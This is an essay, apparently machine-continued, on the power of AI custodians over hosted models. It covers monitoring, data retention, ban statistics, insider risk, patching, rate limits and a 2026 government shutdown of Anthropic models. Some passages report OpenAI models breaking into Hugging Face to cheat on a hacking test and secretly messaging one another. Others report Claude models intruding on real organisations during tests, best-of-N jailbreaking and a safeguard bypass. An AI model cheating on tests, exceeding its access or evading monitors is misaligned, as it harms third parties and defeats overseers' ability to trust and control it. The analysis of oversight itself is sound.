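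In a conversation published by Persuasion, Pettit gives the example of the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. Parliament withdrew the tax in the 1760s but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists objected to the declaration even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

A newspaper that uses the benevolent owner's model for research is in a similar position. Its editors might drop a critical article about the owner simply because the owner could read their conversations or cut them off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) mentions a related argument from feminist philosophers that if domination required actual interference, a woman who avoided interference by flattering a powerful man or keeping away from him would not count as dominated.

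Pettit holds that only outside checks reduce domination, so the owner cannot solve this by promising to behave well. He would therefore still object if premise 5 were true and the custodian did use the levers for the public. Amodei has expressed some unease about his own position, telling an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which he said had come about "almost by accident" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

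How much the owner's power matters depends on what people need the model for. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as free speech and the choice of an occupation. An owner who can read the private conversations of half the country threatens these liberties, while one who can withdraw a picture generator hardly does.

### Does every safeguard dominate somebody?

Critics say Pettit's idea of domination covers too much. A gentle giant could hurt almost anyone, and any group of neighbours could gang up on one of them. If these possibilities are enough for domination, nobody can escape it, and it makes little sense to complain about the owner in particular. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that people need the power to resist their government to be free from its domination, but that if together they have that power, they can also dominate any individual.

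The same difficulty arises with custodians. If a new law lets a board overrule the benevolent owner, the users depend on the board as well, and a court that could overrule the board would also have power over the users.

Pettit's defenders reply that power a group could possibly have is different from power it can readily use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a professor facing a class with a homeless person who walks into an expensive restaurant. The students could in theory drive the professor out, but none of them expects the others to join in. The diners and staff can expect one another's support in removing the homeless person, who therefore has good reason to take their power seriously. Heavy penalties also make people less able to interfere at will.

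Pettit's answer to who guards the guardians is for the public to share control through elections, courts, a free press and rights that no temporary majority can remove. For a custodian, this suggests dividing the power instead of moving it to a stronger guardian. A board that can veto the owner's decisions but cannot run the model has less power over users than the owner had alone. The board and the owner could still collude, so some domination remains, but they would have to agree first.

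Pettit's view doesn't automatically favour open release either. He counts a burglar or a mugger as a dominator, even if their opportunity to interfere with someone is brief. Publishing a model that is good at hacking would give many strangers that kind of opportunity while reducing the owner's power.

### Is capture too speculative?

A sceptic can grant all this and still think that capture deserves little weight. Criminals already use AI for fraud and hacking, whereas nobody has used it to stage a coup. The sceptic would therefore not give up protection against these criminals to guard against a hypothetical tyrant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more carefully that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

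Davidson and colleagues argue that illegal orders often fail because soldiers, officials or engineers refuse to carry them out, and that AI could replace these people. They also count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so the ambition to seize power is not speculative. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson concedes that mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but he thinks they are more vulnerable to a leader who removes checks on power one by one, and cites Hungary as a recent example.

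In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to be consulting the stated views of Elon Musk, who controls the company, before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and said it arose from the model's knowledge of who made it. The incident shows that a widely used model can favour its owner without telling its users, although it was not a case of capture.

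Some AI company leaders also take this danger seriously. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei named AI companies themselves as the next risk after authoritarian governments. He warned that they could use their products to manipulate their enormous user bases.

The sceptic is right that a possible coup is a weak reason to publish a model that would help criminals today. But the lack of known captures is weaker evidence against the risk than it seems, because if the people who run the monitoring misuse the model, they also control the records that would show it. Misuse by customers of a hosted model is easier to discover, since their requests pass through the custodian's monitoring and the custodian can publish what it finds.

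## Monitoring: what the custodian sees and who sees the custodian

A criminal who uses a hosted model has to open an account, send requests to the custodian's machines and receive the answers. The custodian can look for signs of misuse at each step and review the records later.

### From sign-up to ban

The custodian first needs to know who the user is, but it usually knows little. An internet address gives a rough location, but a user can hide it with a VPN, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably run from China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and generate comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy. Willing (2026), in *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, found a "near-total absence of identity infrastructure" around the leading models. Anthropic has started asking some users to prove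 who they are, but only for a few uses, judging by the copies of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*.

Automatic screening relies mostly on classifiers, programs that developers train to tell harmful text from harmless text. Because a classifier cannot detect a user's purpose, hosted models would not analyse Hugging Face's logs of the July attack, which were full of malicious commands. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider had no way to check that the logs came from the victim. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy technology, wants users to be able to prove where their data come from, so that a provider can make a narrow exception.

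Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. A thief might ask for a program that lists the accounts on a network, return a week later for one that compresses large numbers of files, and then ask for help with a firm letter about a payment. Each request has innocent uses. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. To notice such patterns, the custodian has to keep requests long enough to compare them, sometimes across several accounts.

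If the custodian concludes that a user has broken its rules, it can warn the user, suspend the account or ban it. It also reports some cases to outside bodies. Anthropic, for instance, sends suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

All these steps depend on requests reaching the custodian's machines, so they do not work for copies of a model that run on a government's isolated systems.

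### Thirty days of records

Many businesses used to have zero data retention agreements with Anthropic, under which the company discarded their requests and the model's answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for Fable 5 and models of similar ability. It now keeps all requests to these models and all their answers for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's cloud service. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company has since extended the rule to Fable 5.2. Nothing changed for people with ordinary subscriptions, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

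According to Anthropic, its staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain circumstances, such as when an automatic system has flagged it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The company deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

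The rule reduced privacy even if every reviewer behaved perfectly. The consultancy Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the rule overrode agreements customers had already negotiated. Forrester also objected that Anthropic alone decides what its guardrails screen for and how sensitive they are, and that the public has no real say.

Records can also reach people the company never meant to have them. Anthropic explains in its report on government requests that American agencies can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to obtain the content of conversations. They can also ask the company to preserve data for 90 days, three times as long as it normally would. For 2024, Anthropic reported receiving between 0 and 99 national security requests, aimed at between 0 and 99 accounts. American law lets companies publish these figures only in broad bands,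 so customers cannot tell whether there were any requests.

Banks and other regulated businesses objected to the 30-day rule, and Anthropic worked out an alternative with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business can keep the records in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automatic systems search the records for signs of misuse and send any alert to the business, whose staff investigate. OpenAI has been testing a similar system. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive a narrow warning signal but not the conversation behind it.

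Both schemes suggest that a custodian can do at least some monitoring without its staff reading what customers write. Anthropic's should work well when someone has stolen a customer's password or one of the customer's employees is misusing the model. It is weaker when the customer itself is the wrongdoer, because the alert goes to the customer, although Anthropic's real-time filters still apply. The scheme also lets only businesses, such as Wells Fargo, keep their own records. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June rule still applies to everyone else who uses these models, which would include a freelance journalist.

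### What monitoring has caught

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. Anthropic (2025) covers the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) the second half, and Anthropic's July 2026 update the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
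| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have. The total includes bans for breaking any of the company's terms, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. The number of users may have grown, or the company may have become stricter. Users won about 3% of appeals in 2025 and about 11% in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic may also be banning more people by mistake. But few banned users appeal, and those who do are probably not typical.

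Anthropic's reports to NCMEC have increased too. It reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, then made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Part of the increase comes from better detection. The company first searched for copies of known images and later added a classifier that can recognise new ones.

*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines a smaller set of cases that are more informative about serious misuse. They are 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered, which is harder. But the share of users whom Anthropic rated as at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months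 to 56% in the second. The worst case was a state-sponsored spying operation, which Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. Claude had carried out most of that attack, with people stepping in at only a few points.

OpenAI describes networks of accounts instead of counting individual bans. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including scams, hacking groups and covert political campaigns. OpenAI found that these groups mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and did not gain new means of attack from its models, though Anthropic's later figures are less reassuring.

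This record supports part of premise 3, that the levers prevent a worthwhile share of serious misuse. Real attackers use hosted models and custodians catch some of them, but it is much harder to say what share they catch.

### Why nobody knows what was missed

Suppose two companies each ban 800 hackers in a year, but the first had 1,000 hackers among its customers and the second had 20,000. Their reports would look the same, though the first company caught 80% of its hackers and the second caught 4%. A fall in the number of bans is also ambiguous, because criminals may have given up or may have learned to avoid detection.

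Another problem is that Anthropic picked its 832 cases because it knew enough about them to study the attackers' methods. A careful attacker who left little evidence would be less likely to appear in the sample, even if Anthropic had banned them.

A company could estimate how much misuse it misses by paying testers to pose as criminals and counting how many it catches. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, similarly ask for the fraction of known bad behaviour that AI monitors flag when watching a company's own models, along with the rate of false alarms. Anthropic's ban totals don't include a detection rate for customer misuse. A test with paid testers would still be imperfect, since real criminals might behave differently.

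It is also hard to know what a ban achieves. OpenAI found that a covert campaign, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write instructions for what appeared to be other companies' video models. Its next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that such groups may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each developer then sees only part of the operation, and nobody may see the part that runs on a downloaded model. Ban totals therefore overstate the harm prevented when banned users move elsewhere. They can also understate it, because a filter may stop an attack without a ban, and the expectation of being caught may deter some criminals.

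### Watching the people who have the model

Much of this monitoring is designed to watch customers. The custodian's staff can use its models before customers can, and sometimes without the same safeguards.

Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 but did not announce it until 7 April. For those six weeks, some of Anthropic's staff had a model with exceptional hacking ability that almost nobody outside the company could examine. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for even longer, about six months, before releasing it in 2023.

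Such a period is reasonable because a company should test a model before selling it. There are also good reasons to make helpful-only versions. Anthropic used one in a trial that measured how much Mythos Preview could help people plan laboratory work with viruses, because refusals would have revealed little about the model's capabilities. But that version would also be the most useful to someone who wanted to misuse the model, and they could describe the work as a test.

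Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report regularly on the danger from their own employees and contractors. They analyze this danger in terms of means, motive and opportunity, as a detective would.

| Question | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Means: how much harm could an insider do with the internal model? | How much more it helps with biological, chemical or cyber attacks than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
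| Motive: does anyone want to do harm? | How it checks people before hiring them, breaches of security rules, and how many people its insider-risk team has flagged |
| Opportunity: could they do it unnoticed? | How many people have each kind of access, including to helpful-only versions, whether it logs every use, and which actions need more than one person's approval |

A regulator could learn a good deal from these indicators that outsiders cannot now find out. If 400 people at a company could use a helpful-only model without anyone logging what they asked, the regulator would have an obvious reason to intervene. Most of the public would still not see the indicators, because Delaney and colleagues would send them to regulators in confidence. They reasonably worry that a published list of defences would help a malicious employee get round them.

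Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also want developers to disclose how senior the people with access are and which uses the company forbids. Seniority matters because limiting access to a few people doesn't guarantee that a model is well protected. If only five people can use it, they might be junior testers whom many colleagues supervise, or the chief executive and four close allies.

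The proposed reports would work best against an employee acting against the company's wishes, but present defences have limits even against such employees. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it did not yet have the security needed to protect its models from sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

The reports would be much less effective against the company's leadership, since the company would write them. An executive could leave a private use of the model out of the logs and then truthfully report that the logs contain nothing suspicious. The regulator would need to check the reports through outside auditors or logs the company cannot alter. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting is not enough by itself and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

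Companies monitor some internal activity. Before July 2026, OpenAI was using AI monitors to read the reasoning of most of the coding agents its staff used. But those monitors were mainly meant to catch misbehaving models. If an executive told an agent to search a rival's private messages and it obeyed, a monitor designed to detect disobedience might not flag it.

### An accident inside a custodian

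OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. The attack showed that serious harm can start inside a custodian without anyone there intending it. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left out the filters customers encounter because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

OpenAI was not running its coding-agent monitors on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. One team had already noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand how important this was.

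Hugging Face found the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. Its staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its models the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had detailed evidence of the attack, but it learned who was responsible only because OpenAI, the custodian, checked its own records and told the truth.

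After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. A misunderstanding with a contractor had left the test machines connected to the internet, and the models had mostly taken the real companies for part of the exercise. The usual monitoring was absent here too. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and found all three cases by the next day, so the evidence had been in its records for up to three months. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

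These cases are some of the best evidence of what monitoring can miss, and that evidence exists because two companies investigated themselves and published the results. OpenAI also had the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate independently. Leaders who had ordered the attacks would have been very unlikely to allow such investigations or publish the results.

Closed custody has an advantage here too, because OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the model mainly responsible, which it could not have done with copies on strangers' computers. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules should make another accident less likely, but they would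 help less against deliberate misuse by the people who write them, since those people could exempt their own project.

### The power to watch and the power to cut off

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how control of a hub can become a source of power in networks such as international banking, where most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can observe what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which an unseen guard could watch any inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

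SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, has been used for both monitoring and revocation. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and the European Union, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Those banks knew at once that they had lost access, but people whose payments the Treasury examined had no way of knowing.

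A hosted model is a hub of the same kind. Monitoring lets the custodian observe users and revocation lets it cut them off, and a government with authority over the custodian may be able to use both powers. Farrell and Newman write mainly about states, which have to get a company to cooperate, whereas the company's owner doesn't have to persuade anyone.

A custodian's power to monitor users deserves at least as much suspicion as its power to revoke their access, although it attracts less attention. People who lose access to a model can complain, go to court or switch to another one, but those who don't know that somebody is reading their conversations will carry on as before. They may reveal more to a chatbot than to a bank. A payment record might show that a politician paid a lawyer, while a conversation with a chatbot might contain the legal problem and the politician's plan for dealing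 with it.

### The Greek wiretaps

In 2004 and 2005, intruders took over a surveillance capability in Greece's largest mobile network, Vodafone Greece. They planted software in its exchanges that tapped the phones of about 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and the mayor of Athens. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

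The exchanges, which the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied, already contained functions that let the police lawfully tap a suspect's calls, so the intruders did not have to build a tapping system. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that operators use to manage and log lawful taps. The planted software switched on the tapping functions directly, sent a copy of each call to a second set of mobile phones, and hid its activity from the people who ran the exchanges.

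The tapping went on for months and was discovered by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and the update stopped some text messages from being delivered. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the planted program in March. Vodafone then had it removed, which warned the intruders before the authorities could trace the phones receiving the calls. Vodafone also lost or destroyed records that might have helped, including visitors' logs that it kept for only a limited time. The public heard about the affair in February 2006, almost a year after Vodafone had.

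The intrusion at Vodafone did not require a corrupt employee, although the intruders knew the equipment so well that many people suspected inside help. The telephone network had a built-in way to listen to anyone, and the safeguards were designed for people who used it in the approved way. Similarly, Anthropic's log of who reads retained conversations would expose an approved reviewer who was prying, but it might not record someone who reached the conversations by another route.

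Keeping businesses' records in their own cloud storage reduces this danger, because an intruder would have to break into many separate stores instead of one. It offers less protection from the custodian itself. On ordinary servers, a model has to receive a request in readable form to answer it, so whoever controls the service could copy conversations as they arrive, as the software in Athens copied calls.

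## Patches, rate limits and withdrawal: who decides

When monitoring finds a fault in the model or a criminal using it, the custodian can change the model, limit a user's requests or end access. The custodian doesn't need anyone's consent, because the model runs on machines it controls.

### Repairing a model and tampering with it

The quickest patch is a new system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation, which users normally don't see. The model receives the new prompt with the next request. A better filter takes longer because the developer has to collect examples and check how much harmless work it blocks. Further training changes the model's weights, which can correct deeper faults but also create new ones. A developer that has kept an older version of the model can also go back to it.

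In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. It released the update on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the reversal was complete for free users and that paying users would follow (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model had also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison (2025) counted five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch, so such changes were routine.

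A central patch can spread a fault as easily as a fix. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and they had as little say over the faulty update as over its repair.

Two weeks later, someone used the same method to tamper with a model. On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began telling users of the social network X about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about unrelated things. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic, bypassing the company's review of such changes. It did not name the person. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

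Technically, the person who altered Grok did what an engineer does when repairing a model, but the purpose of the change and who had approved it were different. Users noticed because Grok kept raising the same subject where it was irrelevant. They would probably have missed an instruction to favor one party slightly in answers about elections.

An owner who wanted such a change could approve it, and it would pass xAI's review. Publishing the prompts would expose a crude instruction if the published prompt is the one in use, but not a change made through further training. People who run a downloaded model don't get the custodian's repairs, but the custodian can't tamper with their copies either.

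Some changes are hard to classify even when people know about them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions that Anthropic's Fable 5 gave degraded answers about how to build powerful AI models. Anthropic could defend this as a precaution, since such knowledge might speed up dangerous work. But degraded answers would also handicap customers who might become competitors, and the answers alone don't show which motive mattered more.

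### Rate limits

A service enforces a rate limit by counting each account's requests or the amount of text. Once the count reaches a threshold, the service refuses further requests, makes the user wait or charges extra. The custodian can change the threshold in moments and set different ones for different customers.

Limits work best against misuse that needs volume, and are of little use when one good answer is enough to do harm. If each account may produce 200 letters a day, a fraudster with one account needs 500 days to write 100,000 of them. With 500 accounts, the fraudster needs only a day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the custodian can recognise accounts that belong together. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so a limit makes it slower and more expensive.

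The custodian decides how much of its computing capacity everyone else can use, and nobody limits its own use. When Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July 2026 after the shutdown described below, many subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it. This looks like an ordinary commercial decision, but a custodian could use the same setting to hold a newspaper that criticized it to ten requests a day while giving its allies no limit. The newspaper would find this harder to prove than a closed account, because it would see only a slow service.

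### What the option to withdraw is worth

In 1974 economists explained why keeping a decision reversible can be valuable. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a natural area. Since building permanently changes the land, people who wait keep the choice to build later and may meanwhile learn how much the land is worth. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value". In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible projects too often.

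A developer can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall published weights. The option to withdraw is valuable only if people may learn something after the launch and the people in charge would act on it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of proving dangerous, and a dangerous model would do harm of 100. Withdrawal would avert 80% of that harm. The value of the option is then:

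0.10 × 100 × 0.80 = 8

Suppose also that publishing the weights would bring benefits worth 3 more than hosting. The expected harm before any withdrawal is 10 either way, so a developer who ignored the option to withdraw the model would publish. A developer who counted that option would host the model, because the option is worth 8 and publishing adds only 3.

But somebody might withdraw a harmless model, by mistake or to hurt its users. If the chance of this is 15% and the loss would be 40, the expected loss is 6, which reduces the value of the option from 8 to 2. Publishing would then be the better choice. At 20%, the expected loss is 8 and the option is worth nothing.

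| Who would do the harm | Share of harm averted | Chance of wrongful withdrawal | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside users | 80% | 0% | 8 |
| Outside users | 80% | 15% | 2 |
| Outside users | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| The custodian | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The custodian | 0% | 15% | −6 |

The 80% figure has to account for misuse that monitoring misses, damage done before the shutdown, and criminals who switch to an open model. If these reduced it to 40%, the option would be worth 4, and a 10% chance of wrongful withdrawal would be enough to cancel that value.

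Withdrawal may prevent none of the harm done by the custodian itself, because whoever would have to withdraw the model is the one misusing it. Capture would probably also make wrongful withdrawal more likely, since a captor could cut off opponents. The power to withdraw a model, which protects the public from outside users, could therefore leave the public worse off if the custodian is captured.

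An outside authority that can force a withdrawal might recover part of the 80%, but it might also force a wrongful one. People disagree about which of these the American government did in June 2026.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the programme for trusted defenders.

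Anthropic was already on bad terms with the Trump administration. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk.

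Access to Mythos had also caused friction. Herrera and Nolan report, citing the Washington Post, that the government approved a list of 111 trusted organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, but the source denied that Anthropic acted under that threat, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

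The June dispute began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. At 1 p.m. the next day, a government official gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. its customers had lost access to both models.

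A custodian that knows little about its users can revoke access quickly but not precisely. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

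Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei telephoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published it on 16 June. For the first few days, most people who had lost access knew the letter's terms only from Anthropic's description and press reports.

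### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the administration also suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Sacks said the bypass Amazon found could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government had acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw Fable 5.

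*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), sets out the case for acting first. If officials believe that a fault may be giving foreigners dangerous capabilities, they can stop access immediately and examine the technical dispute afterwards. Withdrawal has option value for the same reason, and most of the harm that a shutdown might prevent could occur during a long investigation.

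Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the bypass was narrow, exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and did not justify recalling a model from hundreds of millions of people. It also said that perfect safeguards were probably impossible, so the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

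Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it later tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Meanwhile, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter supporting the company.

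Anthropic was judging its own product, but its claim is specific and others can check it. If the claim is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop this technique, because an attacker could have used another model. The government's wider worry is more reasonable. Anthropic expected someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and Fable 5 had more of these abilities than most models.

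Officials also gave reasons that had less to do with the fault. One told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could make sure its own systems were well enough protected. Another source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if perfect safeguards were impossible, Anthropic might need to change its attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A developer can't test whether it has met a condition like that in the way it can test a patch.

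### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

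Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain an item. The second is an awkward basis for an order that covered every foreign national, including a Canadian office worker with no military ties.

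A more basic question is whether using a hosted model counts as receiving an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 receives only answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if they did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

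The department could reply that users may extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. Under the rules, giving a foreigner the source code counts as an export, but giving them the compiled program does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers the government a better argument, which is that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But that would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers.

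Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Herrera and Nolan quote, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground". No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order lasted less than three weeks, which shows that a shutdown can cause harm and end before a judge rules on it.

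Congress had little more success in checking the decision while it was in force. On 18 June, two House members from each party asked Lutnick for his evidence, his criteria and the name of whoever would decide on restoring access. They requested a reply by 26 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered questions at a hearing in July, after the controls had ended. According to S&P Global (2026), the order had not gone through interagency review, and Kessler's view was that it did not need to. By late July, two members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

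### How access came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they negotiated with several agencies for the next two weeks. A US official told Axios that the company hoped to show it had already dealt with the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged its changes inadequate and asked for more.

For a few days from 26 June, Lutnick, a government minister, chose which organisations could use Mythos 5, one of the world's most capable models. He let Anthropic give it to a list of approved organisations without a licence, while Fable 5 remained under control. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of approved organisations at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick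 reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had promised to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models. Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail:

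- It would give government evaluators early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary safety standard.

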